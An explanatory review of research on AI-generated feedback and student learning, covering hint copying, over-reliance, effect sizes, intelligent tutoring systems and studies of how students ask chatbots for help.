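# Effects of AI-generated feedback on student learning: reliance, bias and the copying of machine hints

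## What is AI-generated feedback, and what counts as learning from it?

AI-generated feedback is a comment on a student's work that a computer model writes, usually within seconds. The model is nearly always a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word and then train further to follow instructions. Some schools and universities build one into their homework software, so that a comment appears when a student hands in an answer. Many students open a chatbot while they work and ask it for help. Much of the appeal is that teachers cannot write individual comments on every exercise. The worry is that a program that can explain a mistake can usually do the whole exercise as well.

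Feedback here is information about work a student has already done, intended to help improve it. A hint is partial help that points towards a solution without stating it, and a student can ask for one before writing anything. *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stresses this difference because students using older tutoring software often requested hints before they had struggled with the problem at all, whereas feedback requires an attempt. The difference is less clear with a chatbot, since students use the same window for both.

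### From a wrong answer to a comment

Suppose a student writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, adding the tops and the bottoms separately. A feedback program puts her answer in a prompt, a block of text that also contains the exercise and an instruction, such as to comment in two sentences without giving the solution. Many prompts also include the correct answer so that the language model does not have to work it out. The model then generates a continuation of the prompt, which is the feedback. Earlier programs differ mainly in that their designers wrote a message in advance for each mistake they expected.

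A prompt from a real experiment looks much the same, only longer. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) worked with an introductory programming course in which students read a few lines of code and describe in plain English what it does. Their prompt explained the exercise and gave five guidelines, one of which was to hold back the answer, then listed the code, some sample correct answers and the student's response. Cao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 and added extracts from the teacher's slides. They wrote one prompt that told the model to give the correct answer and explain it, and another that forbade any mention of the answer. The same model therefore produced opposite kinds of help for the same mistake, and a result obtained with one prompt may not hold for the other.

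The fraction sum could draw any of these replies:

| Kind of reply | What the student reads | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Right/wrong mark | "Incorrect." | Find the error and correct it |
| Hint | "Your answer is smaller than 1/2. Can that happen when you add something to a half?" | See why the method fails, then find a better one |
| Bottom-out hint | "Enter 5/6." | Type it |
| Explained solution | "Halves and thirds are pieces of different sizes, so cut both into sixths: 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6. You added the tops and bottoms separately." | Follow the reasoning, if she chooses to |

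The term "bottom-out hint" comes from intelligent tutoring systems, which followed students through a problem step by step and offered prepared hints long before language models existed. A bottom-out hint is the last in a sequence and states the answer to the step. Designers of these systems already knew about the assistance dilemma, the problem of choosing when to give help and when to withhold it so that students learn most.

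The difference between a hint and an answer is a matter of degree. Chen and colleagues scored each comment from 0 to 2 for how well it concealed the solution. In one case, the code printed two numbers with the smaller first, and the student had only paraphrased it line by line. A comment that invited the student to sum up the overall effect earned 2 points, one that asked what order the numbers came out in earned 1, and one that mentioned the smaller number always coming first earned 0. Any two of the three human raters gave the same concealment score only about 78% of the time. An instruction to "give hints, not answers" is therefore ambiguous for both teaching assistants and models.

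Quality also varies with the model. Chen and colleagues collected comments from OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024, which averaged 8.50 out of 10 on their full scale. Nine human teaching assistants averaged between 5.97 and 9.63, and only two of them beat the model. Older models did worse. In a 2023 study by Balse and colleagues, summarised by Chen and colleagues, half of GPT-3.5's explanations of the errors in 30 faulty student programs contained at least one false statement.

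### Displaced work, copying and bias

Researchers use "reliance" for any case in which a student uses AI output in place of her own work or judgement. Reliance can be harmless, as when a student practising essay structure lets a program fix her commas. It becomes over-reliance when it lowers learning or lets errors through, which can happen in several ways that people often confuse.

Work is displaced when the help takes over a part of the task that the student needed to do herself. If a chatbot rewrites 1/2 + 1/3 as 3/6 + 2/6 and the student adds the two, she has skipped the one step she did not understand. Checking can also be displaced. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised study of essay writing in which students left it to the tool to reread the task criteria and compare a draft with the marking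 scheme.

Copying is a form of displacement in which the student enters or rewords the machine's answer or hint without working it out. For example, she reads "Enter 5/6", types it and moves on. Much displacement involves no copying, and some students who copy an answer go back and study it as a worked example.

Bias from AI feedback is a shift in the student's own judgement towards whatever the feedback contained or left out. Suppose a student half suspects that her answer of 2/5 is too small, but drops the suspicion when the program wrongly marks it correct. A writer who gets three remarks on grammar and none on the argument may likewise conclude that the argument is sound. Bias can affect a diligent student who has copied nothing and skipped nothing. Some of the literature uses the word differently. Chen and colleagues, for instance, use it for a model's tendency to rate its own comments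 above those of people, which is a fault in the model and involves no student.

Each of these needs its own kind of evidence. Copying leaves traces in software logs, for instance when a student types an answer a second after the last hint appears. To detect bias, a researcher needs the student's judgement from before the feedback, or the judgements of similar students who never saw it. Displaced work is the hardest to observe directly because the finished exercise looks the same whoever did the difficult part, but it becomes visible when the student works without the help.

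### Practice scores and learning

Practice performance is how well students do while the help is available. It is easy to measure but a poor guide to learning. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015), a review of decades of experiments, defines learning as a relatively permanent change in knowledge or behaviour that supports long-term retention and use in new situations. It defines performance as the temporary changes in knowledge or behaviour that a teacher can observe during practice or just after it.

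Performance during practice and learning can move in opposite directions even without AI. Rohrer and Taylor (2007), in *The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning*, had students practise finding the volumes of four differently shaped solids. Some finished all the problems on one solid before starting the next, while others did the problems in mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but the mixed group did far better on a test a week later. This is probably because students who work on one solid at a time never have to decide which formula applies, which they must do on the test. A chatbot's help can remove a decision in the same way. The student with the fraction sum may get ten sums out of ten right when a program converts every fraction into sixths or twelfths for her, and still not know when to convert.

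It is therefore important to test students without AI. Several experiments with language models have found that gains made in practice shrink or vanish on such unaided tests. Yan and colleagues cite one in which undergraduates wrote better comments on their classmates' work with AI assistance, but the improvement diminished after the researchers removed the assistance. The Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* describes a trial with 275 students in which both groups with AI help scored higher on a programming task than a group with ordinary web resources, but the three groups did not differ significantly in conceptual understanding. In a high-school mathematics trial by Bastani and colleagues, access to GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but, according to the summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026),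 lowered unaided exam scores by 17%.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), participants who had AI access while studying did better on the test that followed and kept a smaller advantage one week later, so a reversal is not inevitable. Students with AI access were also more likely to break the rules of the first test, so the immediate gain may not all be learning.

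The week's delay also matters because a later test can reveal differences that an immediate one misses. Soderstrom and Bjork describe an experiment by Bloom and Shuell in which high-school students studied French vocabulary either for 30 minutes in one session or for 10 minutes on each of three days. The two groups scored almost the same on a test straight afterwards, but seven days later the students who had spread out their study remembered more. Many studies of AI feedback test only straight after practice, for practical reasons. Cao and colleagues did so, using the same questions as in the pre-test, and they suggest adding a delayed test in future work. The most informative test is therefore unaided, comes some days later and includes sums the student has not seen before.

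### Reading an effect size

To compare studies that use different tests, researchers convert results into an effect size, usually written d. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (sd), which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average.

In an invented example, two classes of 30 practise adding fractions, one with AI comments and one without. A week later, both take the same 20-question test unaided. The class with AI comments averages 13 with a standard deviation (sd) of 3, and the other averages 11 with an sd of 5. Since the classes are the same size, the pooled sd is √((3² + 5²) / 2), or about 4.12. The effect size is (13 − 11) / 4.12, or about 0.49. If the comparison class's scores follow a bell curve, the average student with AI comments does better than about 66% of that class, since 13 is 0.4 of that class's sd above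 its average.

In a second invented pair of classes, one practises with an unrestricted chatbot. During practice the chatbot class averages 17 and the other 12, with a pooled sd of 4, so d = 1.25. On an unaided test a week later the chatbot class averages 10 and the other 12, with the same sd, so d = −0.5. A reviewer who averaged the two effects would report about 0.4 for "academic performance", which reflects neither the chatbot class's much higher practice scores nor its lower test scores.

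Yan and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis that pooled 69 studies of ChatGPT and similar tools and found an average effect of g = 0.7 (g is d with a small correction for sample size). They think the figure mostly reflects success on the immediate task. Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in education*, add that many of these studies describe the treatment loosely or leave unclear what the comparison group did, and they conclude that nobody can yet confidently attribute the gains to ChatGPT. Large averages like this are weak evidence about learning until someone separates the results of tests students took without AI from the rest.

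### Feedback before language models

Feedback research predates AI and provides a baseline. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, pooled 607 effect sizes from studies inside and outside education. Feedback improved performance on average (d = 0.41), but more than a third of the interventions lowered it. Neither sampling error nor the difference between praise and criticism explained this.

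*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020), the fullest later analysis, covers only education, with 435 studies, 994 effect sizes and about 61,000 participants. The average effect size was 0.55, and 17% of the effects were negative. Removing 35 extreme values lowered the average to 0.48. Some of those values came from studies of music as a reward and exceeded 10, which no classroom treatment could plausibly produce. Studies with a control group averaged 0.42. Studies that only compared students before and after averaged 0.63, but that design also counts whatever the students would have learned anyway. Journal articles reported larger effects than dissertations (0.49 against 0.36), which suggests that disappointing results tend to stay unpublished. About 0.4 is therefore a fairer benchmark for a new kind of feedback than the overall average.

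Results varied widely around the 0.4 average. The analysts estimated that more than 80% of this variation reflected real differences between studies and the rest was due to chance. The content of the feedback explained part of it. Rewards and punishments, which contain almost no information about the work, averaged 0.24. Corrective feedback, typically a right/wrong mark together with the correct answer, averaged 0.46. High-information feedback, which also helps students monitor their own attention or strategy, averaged 0.99, though that average is based on only 42 effects.

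The older studies are not good grounds for expecting an effect near 1 from AI comments, even fluent, detailed ones that seem to fit that last category. Half of the effects date from 1985 or earlier, and most concern feedback from teachers, who do not supply finished solutions on request at any hour. The averages therefore contain little information about copying or about AI doing students' work for them. Many of the older experiments also compared feedback with no feedback, while a trial of AI comments may compare them with a teacher's comments or a prepared explanation. An effect near zero in such a trial could mean that the AI comments worked about as well as the teacher's, but it would be a poor result if the other students had received no feedback.

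## What did earlier tutoring software show about students who copy hints?

Researchers could measure hint copying long before chatbots existed, because intelligent tutoring systems log every answer and help request with its time. Much of the evidence comes from the Cognitive Tutors, a family of mathematics and programming tutors that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) reported that about 5% of American middle and high schools were then using them for algebra or geometry.

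### How a tutor follows a student's steps

A Cognitive Tutor breaks each problem into steps for the student to fill in. For 1/2 + 1/3, she might enter each fraction in sixths and then the sum. *Responding to Problem Behaviors in Cognitive Tutors* explains that the software analyses her work with a model of how students think in that subject. The designers write the model as if-then rules, some for correct moves and some for common mistakes. An entry that fits no correct rule turns red. If it fits a rule for a known mistake, such as adding the denominators, the tutor also shows a prepared message.

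A student who is stuck can click for a hint. The standard design has three levels, which Cao and colleagues take from a 2006 paper by the tutoring researcher Kurt VanLehn. A pointing hint directs the student to the right place ("Look at the two denominators"). A teaching hint supplies the rule ("You can add fractions only when they have the same denominator"). A bottom-out hint gives the answer ("Type 3/6 in the first box"). This design was partly a response to copying, because earlier tutors gave the answer on demand and students overused the feature.

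The tutor also estimates what the student knows, which determines how much more practice she gets. In the usual method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, it stores a probability p that she has learned each skill and updates p after her first action on a step that needs the skill. The method allows for slips (she knows the skill but gets the step wrong, with probability s) and lucky guesses (probability g). After a correct first try the new estimate is

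p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

and after an error or a hint request it is

ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)].

Suppose a tutor starts with a probability of p = 0.4 that a student knows a skill, s = 0.1 that she gets a step wrong despite knowing it, and g = 0.2 that she guesses correctly without knowing it. A correct first try raises the estimate that she knows the skill to 0.36/0.48 = 0.75, while a hint request, which the tutor counts as an error, lowers it to 0.04/0.52, or about 0.08. The tutor then allows for the chance that she learned the skill from the step itself. If that chance is 0.15, the two estimates become 0.79 and 0.22. She moves on once the estimate passes a threshold, often 0.95.

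A student who copies a bottom-out hint completes the step but gets more problems of the same kind. In practice, students can still advance by copying. Baker and colleagues point out that the tutor eventually runs out of problems and reassigns old ones, and that teachers move slow students on so they do not fall too far behind.

### Clicking through to the answer

In *Limitations of Student Control*, Aleven and Koedinger (2000) found that students using a geometry tutor waited a long time before asking for a hint and rarely opened the built-in glossary. When they did ask for hints, they tended to go straight to the last one and ignore the earlier ones. Aleven's group later measured this habit and found that 30% of students' actions were help requests in rapid succession, as Roll, Aleven and McLaren report in *The Help Tutor*.

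Baker and colleagues studied how such behaviour, which they call gaming the system, relates to learning. Students game the system when they get through exercises by exploiting the software's feedback and help instead of thinking about the material. For example, they might click for help until the answer appears, or type 1, 2, 3, 4 until a number is right. The study followed 70 students aged about 12 to 14, in five classrooms, through two lessons with a tutoring program on drawing scatterplots. Two observers collected 563 observations, watching the students one at a time, in a fixed order, for 20 seconds each. They watched out of the corner of the eye so that students would not notice.

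Gaming took up only 3% of the time, and observers saw 24% of the students do it at least once. But it was the only off-task behaviour with a statistically significant relation to scores on the test after the lessons. The correlation was −0.38 (0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one), so gaming accounts for about 14% of the variation in scores. Off-task chat took up 11% of the time but had a correlation of only −0.19, so less time on task is unlikely to be the only reason gaming was linked to lower scores.

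Weak students may game the software because they are lost, in which case they would have done badly anyway. The eight students who gamed most had averaged 8% on the pre-test, against 49% for the students who never gamed. Baker and colleagues therefore compared the eight with 24 students who never gamed but had started equally weak, averaging 7%. After the lessons, the frequent gamers averaged 44% and the other 24 averaged 68%. The gap is large, but with so few gamers it could still be due to chance (p = 0.10). The groups may also have differed in something the pre-test did not measure, such as confidence.

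Boredom is an unlikely cause, since frequent gamers spent about as much time on other off-task behaviour as everyone else (15% against 14%). Baker and colleagues suggest that these students may care more about finishing than about learning, or may game on the steps they find hardest. The second explanation would account for how a few minutes of gaming could do so much damage. A 2008 article, *Why students engage in gaming the system behavior in interactive learning environments*, estimates that 10–40% of students game at least some of the time across the tutoring systems studied.

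SQL-Tutor teaches university students to write database queries, and its high-level help gives them part or all of the solution. *How Does Students' Help-Seeking Behavior Affect Learning?* (Mathews and Mitrovic, 2008) found that students who asked for this help very often learned most slowly and shallowly. Judging by their logs, they seemed to be using a "guess and copy" strategy. Moderate users had the highest learning rates. Students who hardly ever used the help were a mixture of experts and beginners who would not ask. A companion study, *Analysing High-Level Help-Seeking Behaviour in ITSs* (Mathews, Mitrović and Thomson, 2008), sorted the students of two tutors into ten groups by how often they used high-level help and found a similar pattern in both.

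These are correlations, and the heaviest users in SQL-Tutor were also attempting problems far beyond them, which could have caused both the copying and the slow learning. The choice of analysis can even reverse the result. *Does help help?* (Beck, Chang and colleagues, 2008) used three methods to estimate the effect of help in a reading tutor. Two gave a negative effect. The third, which estimates the student's knowledge and the effect of help together, gave a positive effect on both the current attempt and long-term learning. Students need help mostly on things they do not know, so a method that corrects too little for this will make help look more harmful than it is. The log studies are therefore good evidence that clicking through hints is common and goes with poor learning, but weaker evidence of how much harm it does.

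### When a copied answer becomes a worked example

A bottom-out hint is also a solved step, and students can learn a lot from solved problems if they explain the solution to themselves. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, argued that some students click past the vague hints because they want an example to study. They looked for these students in the logs of 39 people who had used a geometry Cognitive Tutor, about half of whom also had to name the theorem behind each correct answer.

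The difficulty is that a log records when a student types and clicks, but not when she thinks. If she enters the answer from the hint and then ponders it, the pondering shows up as extra time on the next step. Shih and colleagues therefore estimated thinking before the answer and reflection after it separately for each student, and added them:

hint time = (T₁ − E) + (T₂ − U)

T₁ is the student's typical time between seeing a bottom-out hint and entering the correct answer. E is her fastest time for any answer, usually about a second, and represents typing alone. T₂ is her typical time on the next action. U is her typical time on the action after a step she solved without a bottom-out hint, when she is assumed to have little left to reflect on. "Typical" means the median, because a single long pause, such as a coffee break or a chat, would distort an average. The longest gap in the logs was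 over 25 minutes.

A hypothetical student takes 8 seconds to enter an answer after a bottom-out hint, and her fastest entry takes 1 second, so she thinks for about 7 seconds. If her next action takes 9 seconds, compared with 6 after a step she solved herself, she reflects for another 3, and her hint time is 10 seconds. A student who types the answer immediately and moves on has a hint time close to zero.

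Among the 18 students in the analysis who did not have to name theorems, hint time had a correlation of 0.48 with the gain from pre-test to post-test, compared with 0.23 for total time on task. For the 19 students who had to name theorems, the request for a theorem allowed a more direct measure of reflection, which had a correlation of 0.41 with the gain. Having to name theorems did not lengthen hint times on average, so asking students to justify an answer may not be enough to make them spend longer on a hint. Students whose hint times grew during the study gained more.

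The samples are small, and students chose for themselves whether to pause, so those who spent longer on hints may have learned more because they were conscientious. Still, the study is consistent with Baker's, in which observers recorded gaming only when a student made several rapid guesses or help requests within 20 seconds. Both suggest that the number of bottom-out hints a student opens is a poor measure of copying unless we also know how long the student spends on them.

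### Attempts to change the habit

Designers first tried to make misuse harder by removing bottom-out hints or delaying each new level of help. Baker and colleagues warned that this could lead to an arms race with students and penalise the majority who use help sensibly. They preferred software that detects gaming and responds only to the students who do it. In 2006, Baker's group reported on a system of this kind, in which an animated character showed displeasure at gaming and gave extra exercises on the material the student had skipped. Students gamed less with it, and those who received many of the extra exercises learned considerably more than gaming students usually did.

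Roll and colleagues tried to teach students how to use help well. Their Help Tutor ran inside the geometry tutor and commented on how students used help, for example when they clicked through hints too fast to read them. In a study with 58 students, it improved their use of help. In another study, with 67 students, which added lessons on seeking help and judging one's own knowledge, the improvement lasted into the following month, after the comments had stopped.

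However, *Help Helps, But Only So Much* (2016), a review of the project by Aleven and colleagues, concludes that students used help more deliberately but did not learn more geometry. *When Students Should Seek Help* describes other attempts to support help-seeking in tutoring systems, which had also failed to improve learning. It suggests that designers did not know enough about when students need help, and finds that help is best early in the learning process. If clicking through hints were the main cause of poor learning, a program that reduced it should have had some effect on test scores. Perhaps the habit is largely a symptom of poor learning, or perhaps students who slowed down did not use the extra time to think.

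### Immediate or delayed correction

Researchers also tested when tutoring software should correct a mistake, mostly with students learning the programming language LISP. In *Locus of Feedback Control in Computer-Based Tutoring*, Corbett and Anderson (2001) compared four versions of a programming tutor. One made students correct each error at once, another only flagged errors, a third checked the work when the student asked, and a control version gave no feedback. Students with immediate correction finished the exercises fastest and did as well on later tests as the other two groups with feedback.

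An earlier paper, Schooler and Anderson's *The Disruptive Potential of Immediate Feedback* (1990), is less favourable. In its first experiment, immediate feedback cut practice time by 40% without harming learning. In the second, which gave students less support during the test, those who had practised with immediate feedback again finished practice sooner, but they were slower on the test and made twice as many errors. Schooler and Anderson argue that immediate correction takes up working memory and deprives students of practice in finding their own mistakes. The two papers differ less than they seem to, since immediate feedback saved time in both. A disadvantage appeared when students were tested without the support they had practised with, as happens when a student practises with a chatbot and then sits an exam alone. These experiments tested feedback given during an attempt, which is separate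 from productive failure, the idea of delaying teaching until students have tried a problem.

### The assistance dilemma in numbers

Too much help and too little help both have costs. With too little, students may flounder and waste time, and with too much they may disengage or fail to form lasting memories, as LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* puts it (LearnLab is a research centre for the science of learning based in Pittsburgh). Koedinger and colleagues (2008) turned this trade-off into a formula, which Pavlik and Koedinger restate in *Generalizing the Assistance Formula*:

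L = [P·Sb + (1 − P)·Fb] / [P·Sc + (1 − P)·Fc]

L is learning per unit of time. P is the probability that the student succeeds at a practice step. Sb and Fb are how much she learns from success and from failure, and Sc and Fc are how much time each takes. More help raises P, but it usually lowers Sb because an easy success teaches less.

Here are four invented cases for one fraction problem, with benefits in points of learning and costs in minutes:

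| Help given | P | Sb | Fb | Sc | Fc | Points per problem | L (points per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4.4 | 1.07 |
| One hint | 0.7 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6.2 | 2.14 |
| Answer, copied at once | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – | 1 | 1.00 |
| Answer, studied | 1 | 5 | – | 2 | – | 5 | 2.50 |

With one hint, for instance, the numerator is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 and the denominator is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9, so L is 2.14. In the first three cases, L rises and then falls as help increases, which is the inverted U that Pavlik and Koedinger expect. The last row changes only what the student does with the answer, and this moves the most generous form of help from the lowest L to the highest.

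The formula favors faster methods, so which method is better depends on whether time is scarce. Studying the answer produces the most learning per minute, but using the hint produces more per problem. In two experiments by McLaren, van Gog, Ganoe and colleagues, students who studied worked examples did no better on tests than students who solved problems with or without a tutor, but they needed much less time.

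A teacher cannot use the formula to choose the right amount of help until somebody measures its terms. Pavlik and Koedinger said they had a working model for deciding the interval between practice trials, but only partial progress on other decisions, such as how to mix examples with problems. A single answer seems unlikely. Schmucker (2025) analysed more than 43,000 possible pieces of assistance, such as hints and definitions of key words, with data from one million students, and found no type that was best for every question.

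### Average gains

Students learned from tutoring systems despite the misuse. VanLehn's 2011 review, *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems*, gives an average effect of d = 0.76 for systems that checked each step, compared with no tutoring, which is almost the same as the 0.79 for human tutors. Programs that checked only the final answer averaged 0.31.

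Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, found a median effect of 0.66 standard deviations across 50 controlled evaluations. Most of these used tests that researchers or teachers had written to match the lessons, where the average effect was 0.73. On standardised tests it was 0.13. Tests close to the practice material probably overstate the software's benefit, while standardised tests cover much that it never taught, so neither number fully measures its effect. The same question arises in any chatbot trial where the researchers write their own test.

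### What a chatbot changes

A student who games a Cognitive Tutor gets the answer to one step but still has to deal with the next. A general chatbot has no fixed sequence of hints and will usually write out the whole solution on request. Students can ask it for hints, but few seem to do so unprompted. In *Beyond Access*, Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026) gave one group of undergraduates in a statistics course in Tehran free use of OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini during practice. Only 7% of that group's chat records included requests for stepwise hints, compared with 41% in a group trained in how to ask. A designer can restore the sequence with a prompt, as Cao and colleagues did by releasing AI feedback in layers, though students learned less that way than from direct answers.

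A chatbot also lacks a checked model of the step. The designers of a Cognitive Tutor work out in advance which entries are correct, whereas a language model judges each one afresh and may be wrong. This affects when it helps as well as what it writes. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had four language models watch a simulated student, itself a small language model, reason through 1,500 problems. The models stepped in on 90% of the problems, on average after seeing 18% of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 interrupted in 98% of the cases where the student would have reached the right answer alone. When the models were given the finished attempt and told whether it was correct, they interfered with fewer than 3% of correct attempts. On a set of brain teasers, human volunteers waited longer and gave targeted hints, while the models tended to give complete solutions. No real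 students took part, so the results cannot show what a person would learn from this help.

A Cognitive Tutor keeps a running estimate of each skill, so a student who copies 3/6 from a bottom-out hint gets another problem on common denominators. An ordinary chatbot keeps no such estimate, and the student can paste the answer into her homework and close the window.

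## How do students use feedback and help from a language model?

Chat logs record students' own words, whereas older tutoring systems logged clicks and times, and researchers had to guess from a two-second pause what a student wanted. A student who types "Why do the denominators have to match?" wants something different from one who types "1/2 + 1/3 = ?". In much of the research on chatbots in education, researchers sort such messages and compare the results with grades.

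### Asking to understand and asking for the answer

Many of the schemes for classifying how students seek help go back to the psychologist Sharon Nelson-Le Gall's work in the 1980s. Instrumental help-seeking means asking for just enough help to get past an obstacle and then carrying on alone. Executive help-seeking means getting someone else to do the task. *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (2025) gives "Can you just give me the answer to this problem?" as an example of an executive request, whereas a request for a hint would be instrumental.

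In practice, researchers use finer categories. *Using LLMs for Support in High School Programming Education* (van der Velden, 2025), a thesis at Delft University of Technology, sorts pupils' messages to a programming chatbot into ten categories. It counts questions about a concept, a piece of code or an error message as instrumental, and pasting in the exercise or writing "fix this code" as executive. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) also lists help avoidance, in which a student keeps struggling without asking for help. Chat logs are poorly suited to detecting help avoidance because they contain only the messages students sent.

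Two people can label the same message differently. A second coder labelled 80 of van der Velden's messages and mostly agreed with him (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.84). Agreement was harder to reach in *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning*, in which Park, Orozco Vasquez and Conati sorted students' reports of their AI use. On the first attempt, two of the researchers agreed no more often than chance would predict, so the team redefined the categories and settled the remaining cases by discussion. Language models now do much of this sorting. Van der Velden's classifier matched the human labels 72% of the time on the ten categories, and 82% of the time when it only had to distinguish instrumental, executive and other messages.

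Even a perfect classifier could not determine why a student sent a message. *What the submission does not show* (2026) notes that a student may ask for an explanation of a term because the last reply confused her, because the assignment requires it, or because she wants text to hand in. The paper also compares chat logs with the mathematics that students submitted. Some students handed in the model's reply unchanged, while others submitted work with no visible link to the replies. Automated scores can miss such differences. One score in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) gives the most weight to signs of copying and pasting, including formal wording such as "Calculate" or "Prove that". A student who pastes in a textbook problem and asks where her own attempt went wrong would show the same signs.

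### What students ask for

Many students hardly use the AI help they are given. In two runs of a programming course, only 71 of 166 students sent five or more prompts to the course's AI, according to *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective* (2026). Use is much higher when the chatbot is part of the assignment. In *Impact of Guidance and Interaction Strategies for LLM Use on Learner Performance*, Kumar, Musabirov and colleagues (2023) put a chatbot inside an assignment for a database class, and 138 of the 145 students who completed the assignment used the chatbot. Low numbers in a course log may also mean that students used other AI tools. Some of van der Velden's best pupils told him that they preferred ChatGPT to the course chatbot, and he could not see those conversations.

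The table compares what students wanted in four studies, including those of the database class and van der Velden's pupils. The other two are *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024), which reports two laboratory experiments, and *Regulating the AI Tutor* (Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama, 2026), which covers a mathematics lesson.

| Study | Pasted the task or asked for the answer | Asked for an explanation or clarification |
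|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, first message only | 42% | 54% |
| Lehmann and colleagues, copy and paste blocked | 42% | 31% |
| Lehmann and colleagues, copy and paste working | 64% | 18% |
| Van der Velden, stronger pupils, before the midterm | 15% | 53% |
| Van der Velden, weaker pupils, before the midterm | 56% | 40% |
| Abdelghani and colleagues, requests only | 21% | 25%, plus 37% asking how to do something |

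The share of students who want the answer depends on who they are, how easily they can paste, and how the researchers count. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% mainly wanted answers. "How do I" questions are especially hard to classify, because a student who asks how to add 1/2 and 1/3 may want to learn the method or may want three lines to copy. *How Do I ...?* (Neagu, Messer and colleagues, 2026) classified 6,113 messages from self-study and assessed coursework, and these questions were the most common type.

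Students seldom comment on the AI's replies. In *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (2026), students evaluated what the AI had written in only 2% of 880 messages, while 82% of the messages were requests. Students may still have doubted some replies without saying so, which the message log would not show.

### Good intentions

Abdelghani and colleagues studied 98 students, aged 14 and 15, from three German schools who used a tutor built on the model Mistral Large to prepare for a mathematics exam. Before the chat began, the students ticked their goals on a list of eight. Of these students, 83% chose step-by-step examples, 80% chose tips and strategies, and 70% wanted the AI to check their understanding. Only 12% chose just getting the final solutions.

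About three quarters of the students' requests in the chat were instrumental, but their stated goals mostly did not predict what they asked for. Those who wanted their understanding checked were not significantly more likely to ask for a check, and the typical student never asked for one. The exception was the small group who had said they wanted final solutions. Of their requests, 46% were executive, compared with 19% for everyone else.

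These figures are provisional because a language model did the sorting and human checks were still under way. The software also required students to send at least six messages, which may have prompted questions they would not otherwise have asked. Scores fell from 67.5% before the chat to 56.9% after it, but this is weak evidence that the chat did any harm, because the tests covered different material (linear and quadratic problems before, mathematical modelling after) and there was no group without AI.

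### The model as tutor or as solver

Lehmann and colleagues studied whether the kind of help students choose affects their learning. They first looked at two graduate Python courses at a Dutch university in spring 2023, with 113 students. They could not see who used ChatGPT, so they had GPT-3.5 answer each homework question 50 times and measured how closely each student's code resembled the most similar answer. Students whose earlier answers looked more like GPT-3.5's got lower grades on later questions.

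Weaker students might copy more, which could explain their lower grades, so the researchers used ChatGPT's outages, which prevent copying for reasons unrelated to a student's ability. In that analysis, each earlier answer identical to ChatGPT's lowered later grades by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten such answers would lower grades by 0.6, which is hard to believe in a course where the average grade was 0.95, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The later grades also came from homework, which students could still do with ChatGPT, rather than from an unaided test.

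The two laboratory experiments, in June 2024, did test students without help from a language model. Students at a German university, nearly all of them new to Python, had 45 minutes to work through 24 short lessons, each with an exercise. Half of them, chosen at random, had GPT-3.5 in a chat window. Everyone took a 20-question test before and after the lessons.

In the first experiment, with 107 students, the laboratory's software blocked copy and paste, which nobody had planned. Three weeks later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 69 new students and copy and paste working. They did not randomly assign students to have copy and paste, but comparing the two experiments is still reasonable because the students came from the same pool and the groups without AI scored about the same both times.

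When pasting was possible, students sent an average of 7.7 messages, compared with 4.5 when it was not. Almost all the extra messages were requests for solutions, while the number of requests for explanations stayed the same. In 42% of the cases where students asked for a solution, they had not yet attempted the exercise. They also got through more of the lessons. In the second experiment, the AI group completed 18.0 exercises and the group without AI 14.3. But the AI group improved by 5.0 questions on the test and the other group by 4.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The first experiment also found no significant effect of AI access on the test.

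Lehmann and colleagues conclude that asking for solutions lets students cover more topics but understand each one less. They measure understanding by comparing the test scores of students who completed the same number of exercises. On this measure, being able to paste lowered scores by 1.4 questions. Each request for a solution was associated with a score 0.3 questions lower, and each request for an explanation with a score 0.25 questions higher. But exercises that ChatGPT solved also count as completed, so a student who delegates five exercises is compared with students who did all of theirs, and will almost inevitably look worse. Without the adjustment for completed exercises, being able to paste had no significant effect on test scores, and requests for explanations were unrelated to them.

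Access to the AI made almost no difference to the test scores of students in the lower half for prior knowledge, while the benefit for the upper half was about 2.5 questions larger. Students with AI also rated their own learning higher than their test gains justified.

### Who asks for answers?

Van der Velden's thesis reports the strongest correlations, from a 12-week Python course he taught to 18 pupils aged 15 to 18, who used a chatbot built on Llama 3.1. The more often pupils pasted in exercises, the lower their grades were in exams without the chatbot (a correlation of −0.82 at the midterm and −0.77 at the end). These correlations are hard to interpret because students who are already struggling may simply ask for more answers, as with hints in the older tutoring systems.

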